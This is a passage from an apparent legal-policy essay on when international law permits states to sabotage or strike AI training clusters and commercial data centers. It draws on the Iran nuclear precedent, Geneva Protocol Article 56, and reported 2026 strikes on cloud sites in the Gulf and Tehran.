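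The Security Council could authorize force against an AI project by declaring it a threat to international peace. China and the United States would each veto such a resolution against itself, so this legal route would be open only against a weaker country, which is also the case the Iranian precedent fits best. An American-Chinese agreement to stop a third state from building a prohibited cluster would resemble the effort to contain Iran much more than an attack by either superpower on the other would.

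The legal status of sabotage by software is less clear than that of bombing, but physical damage still matters. The Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of how international law applies to cyberattacks, reports that some of its experts thought Stuxnet amounted to an armed attack. Secretly spoiling a training run would be harder to classify because it would break no machines.

### The special protection of nuclear power stations

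Once fighting has begun, different rules govern what each side may attack. Article 56 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations," even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses.

The article names only those three kinds of installation, and an enrichment plant does not generate electricity. The physical danger also differs, because an explosion at a working reactor could spread intensely radioactive material over a wide area, while the main danger from uranium hexafluoride is that it forms poisonous chemicals close to the site. Bushehr is therefore the Iranian site that the article most clearly describes. Natanz and Fordow have only the general protection that the law gives to civilians and civilian property.

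The treaty's reach is also limited because Iran and the United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party. Rules that bind all states still require an attacker to distinguish military from civilian targets, take precautions and avoid civilian harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including enrichment plants and reactors. They have exchanged lists of their sites every January since 1992, even during several military crises. Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack AI projects could take a similar form, with each side listing the data centers it wants protected. If the promise failed, either side could use the other's list to choose targets, but this matters less for campuses that satellites can already see.

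### When a data center is a lawful target

No special rule protects data centers, so the ordinary test applies. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. All other objects are civilian.

Commercial data centers can meet that test because armed forces rent space in them. According to RUSI, Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a public cloud, and Amazon hosts Maven, a US military system made by Palantir. Fortune reports that the US military used Amazon's cloud to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. The Intercept (2026) asked whether such partnerships make the companies' servers legitimate targets.

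An attacker needs evidence that the particular building does military work and that destroying it would make a difference, so Amazon's military contracts do not make every Amazon building a target. If a building qualifies, the attacker still has to weigh the harm to its civilian customers, which in the Gulf included banks, payment services and government bodies.

Iran said it wanted to find out what the Bahrain site did for enemy forces. That aim fits these rules badly, because the law expects an attacker to establish this before striking, as far as it can. The drone struck near the site, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* also notes from early reports. If it was aimed at something else, the legal questions would be whether that target was lawful and whether the damage to the data center was excessive.

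A separate problem for Iran was that the buildings were in the UAE and Bahrain. Being at war with the United States does not by itself entitle a country to bomb American companies' property in another state. Iran would have to show that the host state had joined the attack on Iran or let others use its territory for the attack.

The same questions apply to Iran's opponents. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. Whether those strikes were lawful depends on what the computers were doing, which outsiders do not know.

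It is harder to judge whether a training cluster is a lawful target than whether a cloud site is. If the cluster also runs models for military planners, that use could make it a lawful target during a war. If it is only training the next commercial model, the attacker would have to rely on the cluster's purpose, meaning its intended future use. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and accepts attacks on industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, which could cover large AI developers. Even under that view, the attacker must expect a definite military advantage, which would be hard to show if a copy of the weights was already running elsewhere.
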